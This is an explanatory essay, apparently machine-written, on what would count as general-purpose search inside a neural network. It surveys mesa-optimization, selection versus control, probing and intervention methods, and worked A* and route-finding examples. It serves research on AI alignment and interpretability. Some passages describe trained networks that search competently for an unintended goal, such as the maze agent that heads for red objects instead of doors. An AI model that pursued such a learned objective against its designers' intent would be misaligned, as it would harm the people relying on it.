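# What would count as general-purpose search inside a neural network

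## Why it is hard to say whether a network searches

In computer science, search means solving a problem by going through possible solutions until one meets the goal. Route planners and most chess programs search, using procedures that programmers wrote by hand. A neural network, by contrast, is a very large set of numbers that a training process adjusts a little at a time until the network's outputs are good. Nobody writes down the procedure that the finished network follows, so nobody can read its source code to check whether it searches.

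Researchers disagree about whether trained networks search and about what "search" means. Search in the narrow sense is a process that generates several candidate solutions, evaluates them and returns a good one. Search in the broad sense is any process that takes in any goal from a wide range and returns a plan that achieves it, however it works inside. General-purpose search works for a wide range of goals and problems, but researchers also disagree about how wide that range must be.

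### Training and the trained network

The usual training method is gradient descent. The network receives an example, a formula measures how bad its output is, and the method shifts every number in the network slightly in the direction that would have made the output less bad. This repeats with the next example, often millions of times. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, count this as search because the method moves through possible settings of the numbers towards better ones. But this does not show whether the trained network itself searches. They give the example of a bottle cap. A designer searched through possible shapes for one that holds water in a bottle, but the cap itself does not search.

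According to *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), whether a network searches depends on the algorithm inside it, so good results alone cannot establish that it does. The paper uses the term mesa-optimizer for a trained network that itself searches for outputs scoring high on an objective represented inside it. Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote the paper, later said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that optimization is "notoriously difficult to define" and that the paper had settled on a mechanistic definition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of networks, describes the underlying difficulty: people specify how a model learns, but not what it learns.

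Training adjusts a network's weights, which are numbers that normally stay fixed afterwards. An input, such as a chess position, enters the network as a list of numbers. The first layer combines this list with its weights to produce a new list, the next layer does the same with that one, and the last layer gives the output. These temporary numbers are called activations, and one run from input to output is called a forward pass. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its results to a running total that later layers use. If h is the total before a layer, the total after it is h + a + m, where a is information from other positions in the text and m is the result of a further calculation done separately at each position.

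A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can take in sequence during one forward pass. The essay *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) argues that a search that needs a long sequence of steps therefore cannot run within one pass. It also argues that because the layers do not share weights, a routine that the search needs repeatedly, such as one for scoring positions, would have to develop separately at each depth.

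Both limits are weaker in some other settings. A recurrent network sends its activations back through the same weights, so it can repeat a routine. A language model can write a chain of thought, which is intermediate text it produces before its answer. Each new piece of text takes another forward pass, which reads the text before it. A language model could therefore search across its written text without searching inside any single pass.

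### Three programs that give the same answers

In this example, four towns lie at the corners of a rectangle, with Alder in the south-west, Birch in the south-east, Cedar in the north-east and Dale in the north-west. Straight roads run from Alder to Birch (40 km), Birch to Cedar (30 km), Alder to Dale (30 km) and diagonally from Alder to Cedar (50 km). No road runs from Cedar to Dale. The task is to give the shortest route between any two towns.

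One program is a table of memorised routes, with an entry for each of the twelve possible trips. Another heads towards the goal by always taking the road to whichever neighbouring town is closest to the destination in a straight line. This rule is a heuristic, meaning that it gives or guides an answer without fully comparing alternatives. The last is a path-finding program, which builds alternative routes, adds up their lengths and returns the shortest.

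For a trip from Birch to Dale, the table lists the route Birch–Alder–Dale. The rule gives Alder as the next stop because Alder is 30 km from Dale and Cedar is 40. The path-finder compares the 70 km route through Alder with the 110 km route through Cedar and Alder. All three programs give the same route, and they also agree on the other eleven trips. Someone who sees only the questions and answers for these twelve trips cannot tell which program is running. Likewise, Barez and colleagues note that two networks can match on every input and output while one computes something robust and the other relies on brittle shortcuts.

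Suppose a flood closes the road from Alder to Dale and a new 40 km road opens from Cedar to Dale. Six of the table's twelve entries are now useless because they use the closed road. The rule fails on only one trip, Birch to Dale, where it still leads to Alder first and so takes 130 km instead of 70. The path-finder, given the new map, gets all twelve trips right. A new map therefore exposes memorisation quickly, but exposing a heuristic takes a case where its answer differs from the best one. A tester who skipped the trip from Birch to Dale would have seen no difference between the rule and the path-finder.

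A new goal can also distinguish the programs. Suppose the diagonal road now has a toll, and the goal is the cheapest route from Alder to Cedar instead of the shortest. The path-finder needs only a different way of scoring routes to return the road through Birch, while the table and the rule still give the diagonal. A new destination among the four towns would not distinguish them, because all three programs already accept any destination.

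Running time makes no difference with four towns. On a map with thousands of towns, a path-finder that keeps the best route found so far may have a poor route after a second and a much better one after a minute. The table and the rule finish early and gain nothing from the extra time.

None of this proves that a system searches. A bigger table could cover the flooded map, a cleverer rule could allow for tolls and closed roads, and a program that repeatedly refined a single route would also improve with time. Chess raises the same problem on a larger scale. NicholasKees and janus observe that a program much shorter than a book of memorised openings could arrive at the same moves by searching through their consequences, though it would take more computation to run. Someone who saw only the moves could not tell whether the book or the program had produced them.

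### Cases that nobody disputes

The path-finder in the example could be A* ("A-star"), a standard method for finding routes. A* keeps a list of partial routes and always extends the one with the lowest value of f = g + h, where g is the distance covered so far and h is an estimate of the distance left, such as the straight-line distance to the goal. If the estimate is never too high, A* returns the shortest route. On the flooded map, a trip from Birch to Dale starts with two partial routes that both score 70, one to Alder (40 + 30) and one to Cedar (30 + 40). Extending the Alder route only leads round to Cedar with a score of 130, while extending the Cedar route reaches Dale at 70.

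Monte Carlo tree search chooses moves in games that have too many possible continuations to list. Each round follows a line of moves down a growing tree, adds a new position at the end, estimates how good that position is, and credits the result to every move on the line. Later rounds mostly explore moves that have done well, but some explore moves that have hardly been tried. At the end, the method usually plays the move with the most visits.

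AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, combines a neural network with a Monte Carlo tree search. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) describes how the network takes a position and returns promising moves and an estimate of the outcome, and how the tree search calls the network repeatedly. In training, each search ran 800 simulations, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). AlphaZero as a whole therefore searches, because its programmers built it to. It is an open question whether a forward pass of the network alone, with the tree search switched off, does anything similar.

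The thermostat is at the other end. It measures the temperature, turns the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough, and never compares one course of action with another. In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski uses it as an example of control, which steers towards a result through feedback, as opposed to selection, which tries out options and picks among them. Anyone can replace a thermostat's goal by turning the dial, so a replaceable goal is not enough to make something a search.

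### Probes and interventions

A network's answers do not settle whether it searches, so researchers look at its activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read information from these activations. They run the network on many inputs, record the activations h at some layer, and label each input with the property of interest, such as whether the king is safe in a chess position. They then fit weights w so that the weighted sum w·h predicts the label, and test the predictions on inputs not used for fitting. If the predictions are accurate, the activations contain information that predicts the property.

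A successful probe does not show that the network uses the information the probe finds. A network could work like the table of memorised routes, with activations that record only the start and the destination. On a fixed map, these determine the length of the second-best route, so a flexible enough probe could read off that length even though the network compares no routes. In chess, NicholasKees and janus point out that a probe that seems to find "king safety" in AlphaZero's network may be picking up the number of pieces on the board, which correlates with it. More generally, the review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that what one can infer from a successful probe is "less obvious" than the success itself. One common check is to train the same probe on random labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its original success means little, but even a probe that passes this check shows only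 that the information is present.

To find out about use, researchers turn to interventions: they change, delete or replace internal activity or weights and see what the network then does. To delete what a linear probe reads, for example, they can remove the part of h that lies along w,

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w,

and let the forward pass continue from h′. If the answers get worse, the deleted information was probably doing some work. Or they can run the network on two inputs and copy part of the activity from one run into the other. If the output moves towards what the first input called for, the copied part carries information that the network uses.

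Measurements also show a gap between the information a network contains and the information it uses. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that a linear method could recover hierarchical relations between words from all four language models tested, but how much the recovered directions influenced the models' predictions varied greatly. In one of the models, Qwen3 14B, the relations were often fairly easy to recover but only weakly affected the output.

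Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truth in a language model that was labelling factual statements True or False. They split the model's activations into thousands of simpler components and deleted small groups of them. Deleting components that strongly affected both the probe and the model's answer flipped up to 27% of answers. Deleting components that mattered mainly to the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%. The size of the gap between the first two figures is uncertain, because they were closer in repeat runs, at about 10% and 6%, and the study covers only one model, with nine billion parameters.

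Interventions are also hard to interpret. If deleting something changes nothing, a backup copy or a second pathway may have taken over, as Barez and colleagues warn. If it makes everything worse, the researcher may have damaged the network in general, because pieces of information inside it are tangled together. NicholasKees and janus add that an experiment often tests something narrower than the claim. For example, if linear probes fail to find candidate moves, the network may still represent them in some other form. The most persuasive result is a specific change in behaviour that the researcher predicted, since general damage would rarely produce it.

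### Why it matters

A network that searches for ways to reach a goal may perform well in situations unlike its training, and in ways nobody expected. When the road to Dale closes, the table fails in a predictable way, while the path-finder finds another route. The new route is useful, but nobody has inspected it, and it might cross land the builders would have put off limits had they thought of it.

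Hubinger and colleagues worry particularly about networks that search competently for the wrong thing. They imagine an agent trained to reach the door in a series of mazes where every door is red. Reaching doors and reaching red things earn the same reward in these mazes, so training does not favour either goal. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the agent might then navigate skilfully to the red objects.

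Demski thinks that a controller with no search inside could also become badly misaligned, though not through explicit planning. Some tasks do not require search. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* points out that a few simple rules suffice for perfect play at tic-tac-toe, so training need not produce anything more there, and suggests that search is useful where it helps a system generalise.

Four tests recur in the debate. Does the network generate and evaluate candidate solutions before it answers? If only the goal is changed, does the same machinery work toward the new one (retargetability)? How many kinds of problem can that machinery solve (generality)? And do its answers improve with more computation?

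## Search as generating and evaluating candidates

*Risks from Learned Optimization* gives the best-known form of the narrow definition. Hubinger and colleagues count a system as an optimizer if it internally searches through a space of possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". This requires a space of possibilities, a process that searches it, and an objective, which is a rule for scoring what the process finds. For the path-finder in the example with four towns, the space is the set of routes from Birch to Dale, the process builds routes along the roads, and the objective is their length. The table of memorised routes contains good routes, but nothing in it searches through alternatives or scores them.

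The search has to happen inside the system, because an observer can invent an objective for anything. For example, a brick scores perfectly on an objective that gives 1 for doing exactly what the brick does and 0 for anything else. Hubinger and colleagues call a goal that an observer infers from behaviour a behavioural objective, and they point out that knowing it is useless for bricks and bottle caps. On AXRP, Hubinger added a practical reason for looking inside, which is that we need to know how simple optimizers are and how readily gradient descent arrives at them to estimate how often training produces them. We can't learn either just from the fact that "optimizer" describes a system's behaviour well.

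The paper gives TreeQN, an agent that estimates how much reward each action will bring, as an example of what such a network might look like. Its designers built in a tree search that runs over the network's internal representation of the game rather than over actual game positions. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that an ordinary network with enough capacity could learn a similar procedure without anyone building it in.

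### Selection, control and the weighing of proposals

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* responds to this definition. Demski defines a selection process as one that can construct any element of its search space, get feedback on how good it is and try again, with only the final output mattering. A controller gets one attempt. A heat-seeking missile, for example, flies a single path, and each turn changes which turns it can make next. The paths it did not take exist only in an observer's analysis, so any measure of how well it chose depends on which alternatives the observer counts.

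The missile also shows that a system can meet some parts of the definition without meeting the others. It may track its target with a simple model of the world and steer by explicit formulae, without trying out alternatives. It would then have a target and a model but no search, and no objective of its own by Hubinger and colleagues' definition. (Demski is not sure that real missiles work this way.) A chess program, by contrast, is a controller with selection inside it. Every move it plays counts in the game, but before each one it tries out many moves that it never plays.

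Demski thinks leaving control out of the definition "isn't obviously right", and ends up unsure whether the distinction is between kinds of system or only between ways of analysing them. For example, one can judge a chess program from outside by its results, or from inside by its game tree. This uncertainty matters less to the question about networks than it might seem, because someone who looks inside a network will still either find alternatives and scores or not find them.

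Oliver Sourbut's *Deliberation Everywhere* treats comparing proposals as essential to deliberation. It divides deliberation into proposing, promoting and acting, where promoting means moving proposals up or down by some criterion. A system that produces a single proposal and acts on it only reacts, like a Venus flytrap snapping shut. An ant colony deliberates about food. Foraging ants try different paths, and the chemical trails they lay draw more workers to the paths that led to good food, even though no single ant needs to compare anything.

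The three accounts differ on plants. Hubinger and colleagues treat plants as bundles of heuristics that evolution selected in advance. Demski likens them to very complex thermostats with no target written down anywhere. Sourbut attributes weak deliberation to climbing plants, because their tendrils spread in several directions, test for support and light, and grow where the test succeeds. The tendrils don't explicitly represent an objective, so Sourbut's account still requires a system to weigh alternatives, but not to store the standard it weighs them by.

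### What an experimenter can look for

The narrow definition is useful because it names parts to look for. If a network generates and evaluates candidates, its activations should contain information about options it later rejects and something that works as a score for each, and those scores should determine what it chooses. Suppose a network finds routes between the four towns, and a researcher locates activity that tracks the 110 km length of the route from Birch to Dale through Cedar. Lowering that value to 60 km should make the network choose the Cedar route over the 70 km route through Alder, whereas a network that had memorised the answer would still choose the route through Alder.

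A system can also fail to meet the definition even if its behaviour looks purposeful. OpenAI Five, a team of agents that played the video game Dota 2 at a professional level, looked as if it was trying to win. Hubinger guessed on AXRP in 2021 that it consisted mostly of heuristics, with little search and no very coherent objective. One advantage of the definition is that this guess could turn out to be wrong.

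According to *Searching for Searching for Search* (2024), safety researchers hoped that finding a network's search process would reveal its goal. But the essay considers this project so "conceptually fraught" that it may not be worth pursuing.

### Why training might favour search

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation. Some tasks need a very complicated policy, but training tends to favour simple solutions, partly because developers often penalise large weights and partly because networks seem to fit simple functions more readily. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a search program can satisfy both demands, because the network stores a short procedure for working out what to do instead of the complicated policy itself.

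A list of every turn in a maze grows with the maze, while a path-finding program stays the same length however many turns there are. A training process that strongly favoured short programs might therefore produce a solver for all mazes from a single long one. The saving depends on the task having some structure, so a classifier trained on random noise would have nothing to compress.

A related argument concerns variety. Let P be the total amount of optimization that training can supply, measured in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining possibilities. Let N be the number of situations, each needing a policy of its own. Let x be the optimization that the trained network does when it meets a situation, and f(x) what training must spend to build a network capable of it. Each situation then receives

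(P − f(x)) / N + x.

Training has to spread the remaining P − f(x) bits over all N situations, whereas the network can apply all x bits of search to each one. If f is smooth and each extra bit of search ability takes more training than the last, the best x is where f′(x) = N, provided f(x) is no more than P. Suppose that f(x) = x² and P = 10,000. With 10 situations, the best x is 5, and search raises the total per situation only from 1,000 bits to 1,002.5. With 1,000 situations, it is best to put all the training effort into search, which gives 100 bits per situation instead of 10.

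Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. It treats f as independent of the number of situations and makes a bit of tuning worth as much as a bit of search. It also puts no limit on x, although they acknowledge in a footnote that a network's computing power is limited. They expect training to favor heuristics when developers spend vastly more computation on training a model than on running it, as was true of many models when they wrote, and they expect a penalty on running time to discourage search. Gradient descent may also have trouble reaching search, because it moves by small improvements and a partly formed search routine may be no better than none.

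### What search costs

Ivan Vendrov's *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) disputes the compression argument. Vendrov, who uses "search" in the narrow sense, accepts that search is often the shortest program for a task but denies that gradient descent selects strongly for short programs.

The rebuttal starts from the fact that the usual measure of a program's complexity, its length, ignores running time. Vendrov's extreme example is bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it is in order. It is probably the shortest sorting procedure, but it needs about 3.6 million shuffles on average to sort ten different items. Human programmers like short programs because their own time costs more than the computer's, so they see search with a simple objective as the natural solution.

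Training a network is a different problem because the developers fix the network's size beforehand, and gradient descent looks for the weights that give the best approximate answers within that size. Vendrov imagines a limit of 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. A shorter program has no advantage under these limits, but every candidate the network evaluates uses some of the available computation. If scoring a chess position takes ten steps, five evaluations in a row use all 50. Scoring a hundred positions in parallel saves steps but leaves only one million operations per step for each position. A network that skipped the comparison could use all 100 million to judge the current position.

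The compression argument could still hold if gradient descent favoured short programs strongly enough to outweigh this disadvantage. Vendrov doubts that it favours them much, since today's networks have far more weights than they need. In the comments under the post, Vendrov argues that training finds functions with a low norm, a measure of a function's size, which is not the same as having a short description. One commenter replies that simple behaviours take up more of the space of possible weights, so training from a random start is more likely to land on them. Vendrov answers with a model that consists of one square table of random numbers. In general, nothing shorter than the table describes what it does, and tables with simpler behaviour are so rare that they have almost no effect on what training finds. The example shows that simple behaviours do not always fill most of the space,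 but the exchange left open how much of it they fill in a deep network.

Vendrov allows exceptions to the argument against inner search. Randomised mazes have few regularities that a shortcut could exploit, so a network trained on them may well learn to search. Evolution had to make the plan of a brain compact enough to fit into a genome, a constraint that gradient descent does not face. Hubinger and colleagues had already made this point about genomes. The argument also does not count against control, so a network without inner search could still steer towards a goal.

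The rebuttal works well against the idea that shortness alone will produce search, but less well against the idea that search is sometimes the best use of a limited budget. That depends on the task, and Vendrov offers no measurements. Hubinger and colleagues could point to chess and Go, where the best programs of 2019 had explicit search built in. Vendrov's counterexample is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, which played at a very high level and very likely did not compare many possibilities before acting. The argument also considers only the budget of a single forward pass, so it does not rule out search across a language model's chain of thought. Vendrov later added a note to the post about two more counter-arguments from John Wentworth, who defines search more broadly.

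### Two candidates or a million

An ordinary thermostat can turn the heating on or off without evaluating both options as candidates. If the room is at 18 degrees and the target is 20, it compares the two numbers and turns the heating on. A more elaborate device might predict that the room will reach 19 degrees in ten minutes with the heating on and fall to 17.5 with it off, calculate that these are 1 and 2.5 degrees from the target, and choose the option with the smaller gap. This device evaluates both options, including the one it rejects, although it would behave like the ordinary thermostat in most rooms.

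The elaborate device technically meets the definition of search. Vendrov avoids this awkward result by treating search as a matter of degree, so that a process is more search-like the more candidates it considers. We can roughly measure this in bits, where each bit halves the possibilities. Picking the best of two options takes one bit, and picking the best of 1,024 takes ten.

The number of candidates a system evaluates can be a poor guide to its effectiveness, though, when the candidates are already good. Vendrov would not call a system very search-like if it ran five steps of gradient descent over a billion numbers and then acted, because nearly all of the optimization would have come from whatever supplied the starting point and the error signal. Vendrov also considers people not very search-like, since they may evaluate only a few dozen possibilities on a hard problem and otherwise rely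 on abstractions and analogies. This makes the definition hard to use for identifying dangerous planners, because a person who compares a dozen good plans can be far more effective than a program that compares a million bad ones.

At the low end, the definition risks counting too much as search. Many game-playing agents score every available action and take the one with the highest score, and Sourbut accepts that they deliberate "in a very basic way". Sourbut adds that one could say the same of an image classifier that scores every label and outputs one, yet Hubinger and colleagues use image classifiers as their example of networks that generally do not optimize. In both cases, programmers wrote the final step that picks the highest score, so that step is not evidence that the network learned to search. To show learned search, the network would have to compare candidates itself before it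 produced the scores.

Whether even gradient descent counts as search is disputed. Vendrov calls it a central example of search, and Hubinger and colleagues count it as an optimizer. Sourbut classes a single step as a reaction, because it computes and applies one update without comparing it to alternatives. Over a whole training run, however, gradient descent visits many settings and measures the error at each. The classification therefore depends on whether one considers a single step or the whole run. The same problem could arise inside a network. If each layer slightly improved a single plan, the forward pass as a whole would have produced and assessed a series of plans, even though no layer compared alternatives.

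### Partial, parallel and hidden candidates

A* may never finish many of the partial routes it scores, so a candidate need not be a complete solution.

A system also doesn't have to consider candidates one at a time. Suppose that each of the four towns, on the map before the flood, stores a number for its distance to Dale, and that all the numbers update at once. Each town's new number is the smallest total it can get by adding the length of a road to the number stored at the other end. Alder's number settles at 30. In the next round, Birch's becomes 70, by way of Alder, and Cedar's becomes 80. A traveller in Birch can now compare 40 + 30 through Alder with 30 + 80 through Cedar and choose correctly. These totals, 70 and 110, are the same ones the path-finder compared, but the system never wrote out a route. A researcher who looked only for routes would miss this comparison of distances and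 conclude that the system does not search.

Some methods solve a problem without generating any candidates. To solve x + y = 10 and x − y = 4, one can try pairs of numbers until a pair fits both equations, or subtract the second equation from the first to get 2y = 6, which leads to the answer without testing any pairs. Vendrov makes this point with Gauss-Jordan elimination, the standard method for larger sets of equations, and finds it "quite strange" to call it a search algorithm. That seems right under the narrow definition of search, however good the method's answers are.

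Probes can miss candidates that a network stores in an unexpected form. NicholasKees and janus argue that an efficient searcher would compress its search space so that good solutions make up more of what is left. The candidates might then be pointers to pieces of the network's own internal concepts, with nothing in them that resembles a board position. The more compressed they are, the harder it would be for a probe to distinguish them from noise. But if every failed probe is taken to mean only that the candidates are better hidden, the claim that a network searches becomes untestable. It remains at least partly testable if its defenders say in advance which change to the network's activity should make it accept an option it had rejected.

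### The expert who is always right

A strong chess player may think of one move, check it and play it. If the first candidate always passes the check, the player never compares two moves and, under a strict definition of search, never searches. Vendrov extends this to the limiting case, in which an infinitely efficient search would be plain control because it would never consider a worse action.

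Much depends on whether checking a move can change the choice. One chess player might notice that a move loses the queen and look for another, while a second player would notice and make the move anyway. Their games look the same as long as their first ideas are good. In a network, a researcher can test for the difference by overwriting the activity that represents the proposed move with a blunder. If the network still plays something sensible, it probably has a way of evaluating proposals, even though it seldom needs one. If it plays the blunder, it had already settled on whatever move that activity represented. By this test, search would be a capacity of the system, which it might not use on a given run.

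Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked Hubinger whether a person who jumps at a loud noise, or conducts an interview because it is in the calendar, is a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger thought so, though not a central example. Comparing every option before each movement would take far too much computation, but people do sometimes compare strategies carefully, and the heuristics they use in between may be products of that comparison. Similarly, a network might search only when a decision is hard, so a sample of quick, routine decisions could miss the search.

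### Where the objective sits

The requirement of an explicit objective is harder to apply than it sounds. Filan asked Hubinger about a badly written maze-solving program. Its variable "my_utility" holds a function that favours long paths, but "my_maximizer" holds, by mistake, a function that minimises, so the program finds the shortest path. Hubinger answered that the program's real objective is the negative of the one its labels suggest, and that a tool that revealed the labels but not the workings would badly mislead a researcher.

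A network's activity is not labelled as something to maximise or minimise. The option that minimises a quantity U also maximises −U, so finding activity that tracks U does not show whether the network selects options with high U or low U. To find out, a researcher has to change the activity and see which way the choice moves.

A goal can also be split between the part of a search that generates candidates and the part that evaluates them. A path-finder that must avoid toll roads can give any route that uses one a terrible score, or it can never generate such routes. The results are identical, but in the second case the rule against toll roads is in the generator, and a researcher who had found only the scoring would miss it. Even the score that A* gives a partial route combines part of the objective (the distance covered) with a heuristic (an estimate of the distance remaining).

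Hubinger replied to such cases by limiting the term mesa-optimizer to models with a relatively coherent search process and objective. Many models have neither, and some of those might still be worth worrying about. Hubinger and colleagues had already allowed for this in a footnote to the definition. They ultimately worry about a system that pushes the world towards a coherent but unsafe goal. They assume that search gives a system enough structure to have such a goal, but admit that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one.

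## Search as turning any goal into a plan

In *What's General-Purpose Search* (johnswentworth, 2022), AI alignment researcher John Wentworth describes general-purpose search as a process that takes in a problem or goal "from a fairly broad range" and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. This broad definition leaves open how the process gets from the goal to the plan. Wentworth thinks it is a mistake to define search by the candidates a system evaluates.

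An observer can still evaluate the process from outside by working out a plan's consequences and checking them against the goal. If someone asks for the shortest route from Birch to Dale and gets the 70 km route through Alder, the plan passes because that route is the shortest. The process counts as search if its plans also pass for many other goals, even if it never compared two routes.

Wentworth's main example is people. The post opens with a man called Benito, whose job over a couple of years included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipping books internationally by Christmas and moderating online debates. He did most of these tasks only once and still did them decently, so he can't have learned a separate routine for each. Wentworth distinguishes planning from the other abilities the job needed, such as gathering information and carrying out plans.

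Wentworth asks only that the search process solve a broad range of problems, ideally in a realistic environment. It does not have to solve every problem with a short description, because that would include NP-hard problems, for which nobody knows an efficient general method.

### How people plan a trip to the shops

Wentworth wrote the post after finding that critics of one of his alignment proposals pictured search as "babble and prune", which means producing candidate solutions, throwing out the bad ones and repeating. He thinks people mostly plan differently, and gives a trip to the grocery store as an example.

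Suppose there are twelve stores and forty half-hour slots in the week. That makes 480 combinations of store and time, before considering routes. A person with a busy week would start with the tightest constraint, the calendar, instead of going through every combination. Suppose the calendar has three free slots. Frozen food has to go home straight away, which leaves only the slot at the end of Thursday. Stores are everywhere, so the person can leave the location until after choosing the time, then pick a store near Thursday's last appointment. The exact route and the space in the car can wait even longer.

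Each step rules out a large group of plans without looking at any of them in full. Wentworth accepts that people do some babbling and pruning, but thinks it accounts for little of their efficiency.

NicholasKees and janus describe something similar in chess. A player may look for threats before looking for moves, because any good plan has to deal with a serious threat. A researcher who looked inside the player's head only for candidate moves would miss the threats the player was considering.

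### A* on a small grid

People need heuristics to plan efficiently, but heuristics tend to be specialised. Straight-line distance helps with driving but not with moderating a debate. Wentworth therefore has to explain how a process that relies on heuristics could handle a wide range of goals. Part of the answer is that there are general methods for producing heuristics. The best understood is problem relaxation, which means ignoring some of the constraints, solving the easier problem, and using that solution as a guide to the full one.

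For example, take a grid with columns a to d and rows 1 to 3. A robot starts at a1 and moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right. A wall fills c1, and the goal is d1. If we ignore the wall, the distance from any square to the goal is easy to calculate:

h = (columns between the square and the goal) + (rows between them).

Programmers call this the Manhattan distance, and Brown University's *Bigger maze comparison* (2022), a set of lecture notes, uses it to run A* on mazes. For the goal d1 it gives these values:

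| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Row 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Row 1 | 3 (start) | 2 | wall | 0 (goal) |

A* adds h to the number of steps already taken and extends the route with the lowest total, breaking ties in favor of the square with the smaller h. From a1 it can go to b1, which scores 1 + 2 = 3, or to a2, which scores 1 + 4 = 5. It goes to b1 first, but the wall blocks the way ahead, so it can only continue up to b2, which scores 2 + 3 = 5. That ties with a2, but b2 has the smaller h, so A* extends it first. The route then continues through c2 (3 + 2) and d2 (4 + 1) to d1 (5 + 0), reaching it in five steps. The squares it evaluates in row 3 score 7, so it never extends a route through them.

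Relaxation also ensures that this heuristic never overestimates the distance to the goal, because removing a wall never makes the shortest route longer. A* therefore returns a shortest route.

If the goal changes to a3 and everything else stays the same, the formula gives a2 a score of 1 + 1 = 2 and b1 a score of 1 + 3 = 4. A* goes to a2 and then to a3, and it never visits b1, where it went first under the old goal. The same program produces both plans, using a different goal coordinate in the distance formula.

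Both sides of the argument over definitions cite A*. Wentworth uses it to show that even textbook search doesn't generate whole plans and test them, and in the first run above, A* completed only one route. Vendrov calls A* a central example of search in the narrow sense, and in that run it scored ten of the eleven open squares along the way. A* satisfies both definitions, so it can't be used to decide which is better.

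### Why subproblems favour a process that accepts any goal

To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, it helps to find a route to San Francisco or Sacramento first. Each of these is also a route-finding problem, so the same program can solve it with a different destination as input. Wentworth argues that even a system with one final goal would therefore benefit from containing machinery that accepts many goals.

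Suppose the robot on the grid has to fetch a key from b3 before it can enter d1. It can run A* once to find the three-step route from a1 to b3, and again to find the four-step route from b3 to d1. A program that could only head for d1 would be useless for the first part. The designer would have to write a second program for b3, and a third if the key moved. One program that takes the destination as an input is shorter than a collection of programs with fixed destinations. NicholasKees and janus draw the same conclusion about systems trained for a single target.

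The argument assumes the system can run the same machinery repeatedly. In a comment on Wentworth's post, Vendrov agreed that subproblems create a strong bias towards search, but only in recurrent networks. A transformer might still write a subproblem down in its chain of thought and work on it in later passes.

### Heuristics that serve many goals

Wentworth also argues that many heuristics depend much more on the environment than on the goal. Someone with little free time benefits from picking a time slot first, whether they are planning a meeting, a holiday or a trip to the cinema. The same rule is less useful for all of these when the person has plenty of free time. Similarly, straight-line distance is a decent guide for road trips between most pairs of places, though it is terrible in some environments.

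johnswentworth (2018), in *Problem Solving with Mazes and Crayon*, had already made this point with a drawing of a maze. A long wall across the middle has only one gap, so every route from the top half to the bottom half goes through it. Someone who has noticed the gap can split any such trip into two easier ones. The gap is useful even for a trip within the top half, because the solver then knows to ignore the bottom half completely. Storing the distance between every pair of points would also help with repeated trips, but Wentworth considers that out of the question for realistic problems.

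Wentworth gives two reasons why this should hold outside mazes. First, problems in the same environment share constraints, such as physical laws, human laws, and limits on time and money. The same few constraints tend to matter because very different goals often require the same intermediate steps, a pattern researchers call instrumental convergence. For example, NicholasKees and janus note that almost any long-distance trip involves booking a flight and getting to the airport. Second, distant parts of the world mostly affect each other through a few summary quantities, while noise wipes out the rest. A planner who learns to influence those quantities can use this skill for many goals.

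A heuristic that works in most mazes can fail badly in a particular one. A commenter on the 2018 post describes the hedge maze at Egeskov Castle in Denmark, where visitors who choose paths that seem to point at the goal end up going round in a loop. Choosing paths that point away from it works better. This fits the claim that heuristics depend on the environment. A general planner would have to notice that its heuristic was failing and find another. Nathan Helm-Burger, commenting on the 2022 post, suggests testing for this ability by checking whether an agent produces new heuristics for new tasks or keeps reusing the few it has.

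### What changed Vendrov's mind

Vendrov had argued that training would not favour search because every candidate uses up computation. In the comments under Wentworth's post, Vendrov wrote that the post had "updated me substantially" towards expecting algorithms like A* inside trained networks, despite the computation they require. Relaxation was a large part of the reason. A network that can produce good heuristics for any problem it is given needs to consider far fewer candidates, so search takes less computation for many goals at once.

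Vendrov did not accept the rest of the case, in which Wentworth repeated the argument from *Risks from Learned Optimization* that training favours compact programs. According to this argument, a program that needs fewer of the network's weights leaves more of them free to vary, so it takes up more of the space that training explores. Vendrov replied that if this were true, developers should be able to train a network with 10 to 100 times fewer weights than GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to imitate it. Vendrov thought that in practice they could manage only about a twofold reduction before performance fell sharply.

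Lucius Bushnaq answered that a twofold reduction is already a lot of freedom, and that the free directions may involve combinations of weights, in which case removing individual weights wouldn't work. Bushnaq also questioned Vendrov's distinction between functions with a low norm and functions with a short description, because early mathematical results suggested that the two might be roughly equivalent. Vendrov said it would be a crux if both exerted about the same selection pressure. Bushnaq said the results linked a network's tolerance for changes in its weights to how few independent features it uses, which is a kind of simplicity but may not be the same as a short description. The twofold figure was a rough, unsourced estimate from 2022, so it isn't strong evidence either way.

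Thane Ruthenis added an argument that doesn't rely on compactness. Agents in the real world keep meeting problems whose answers they could not have memorised, so if failure is fatal, they are under direct pressure to solve new problems. Wentworth agreed that the post should have included this. The argument mainly supports expecting search in the broad sense, because any system that can plan for many unfamiliar goals meets that definition. It gives less reason to expect search in the narrow sense, since a network might acquire this ability without comparing candidates.

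### Lookup tables and linear equations

A definition that ignores how a process works risks including processes that nobody would call search. A commenter on Vendrov's post complained that Wentworth's definition seemed to include lookup tables and "literally every way to solve problems". Wentworth replied that his definition excludes methods specific to a few problems.

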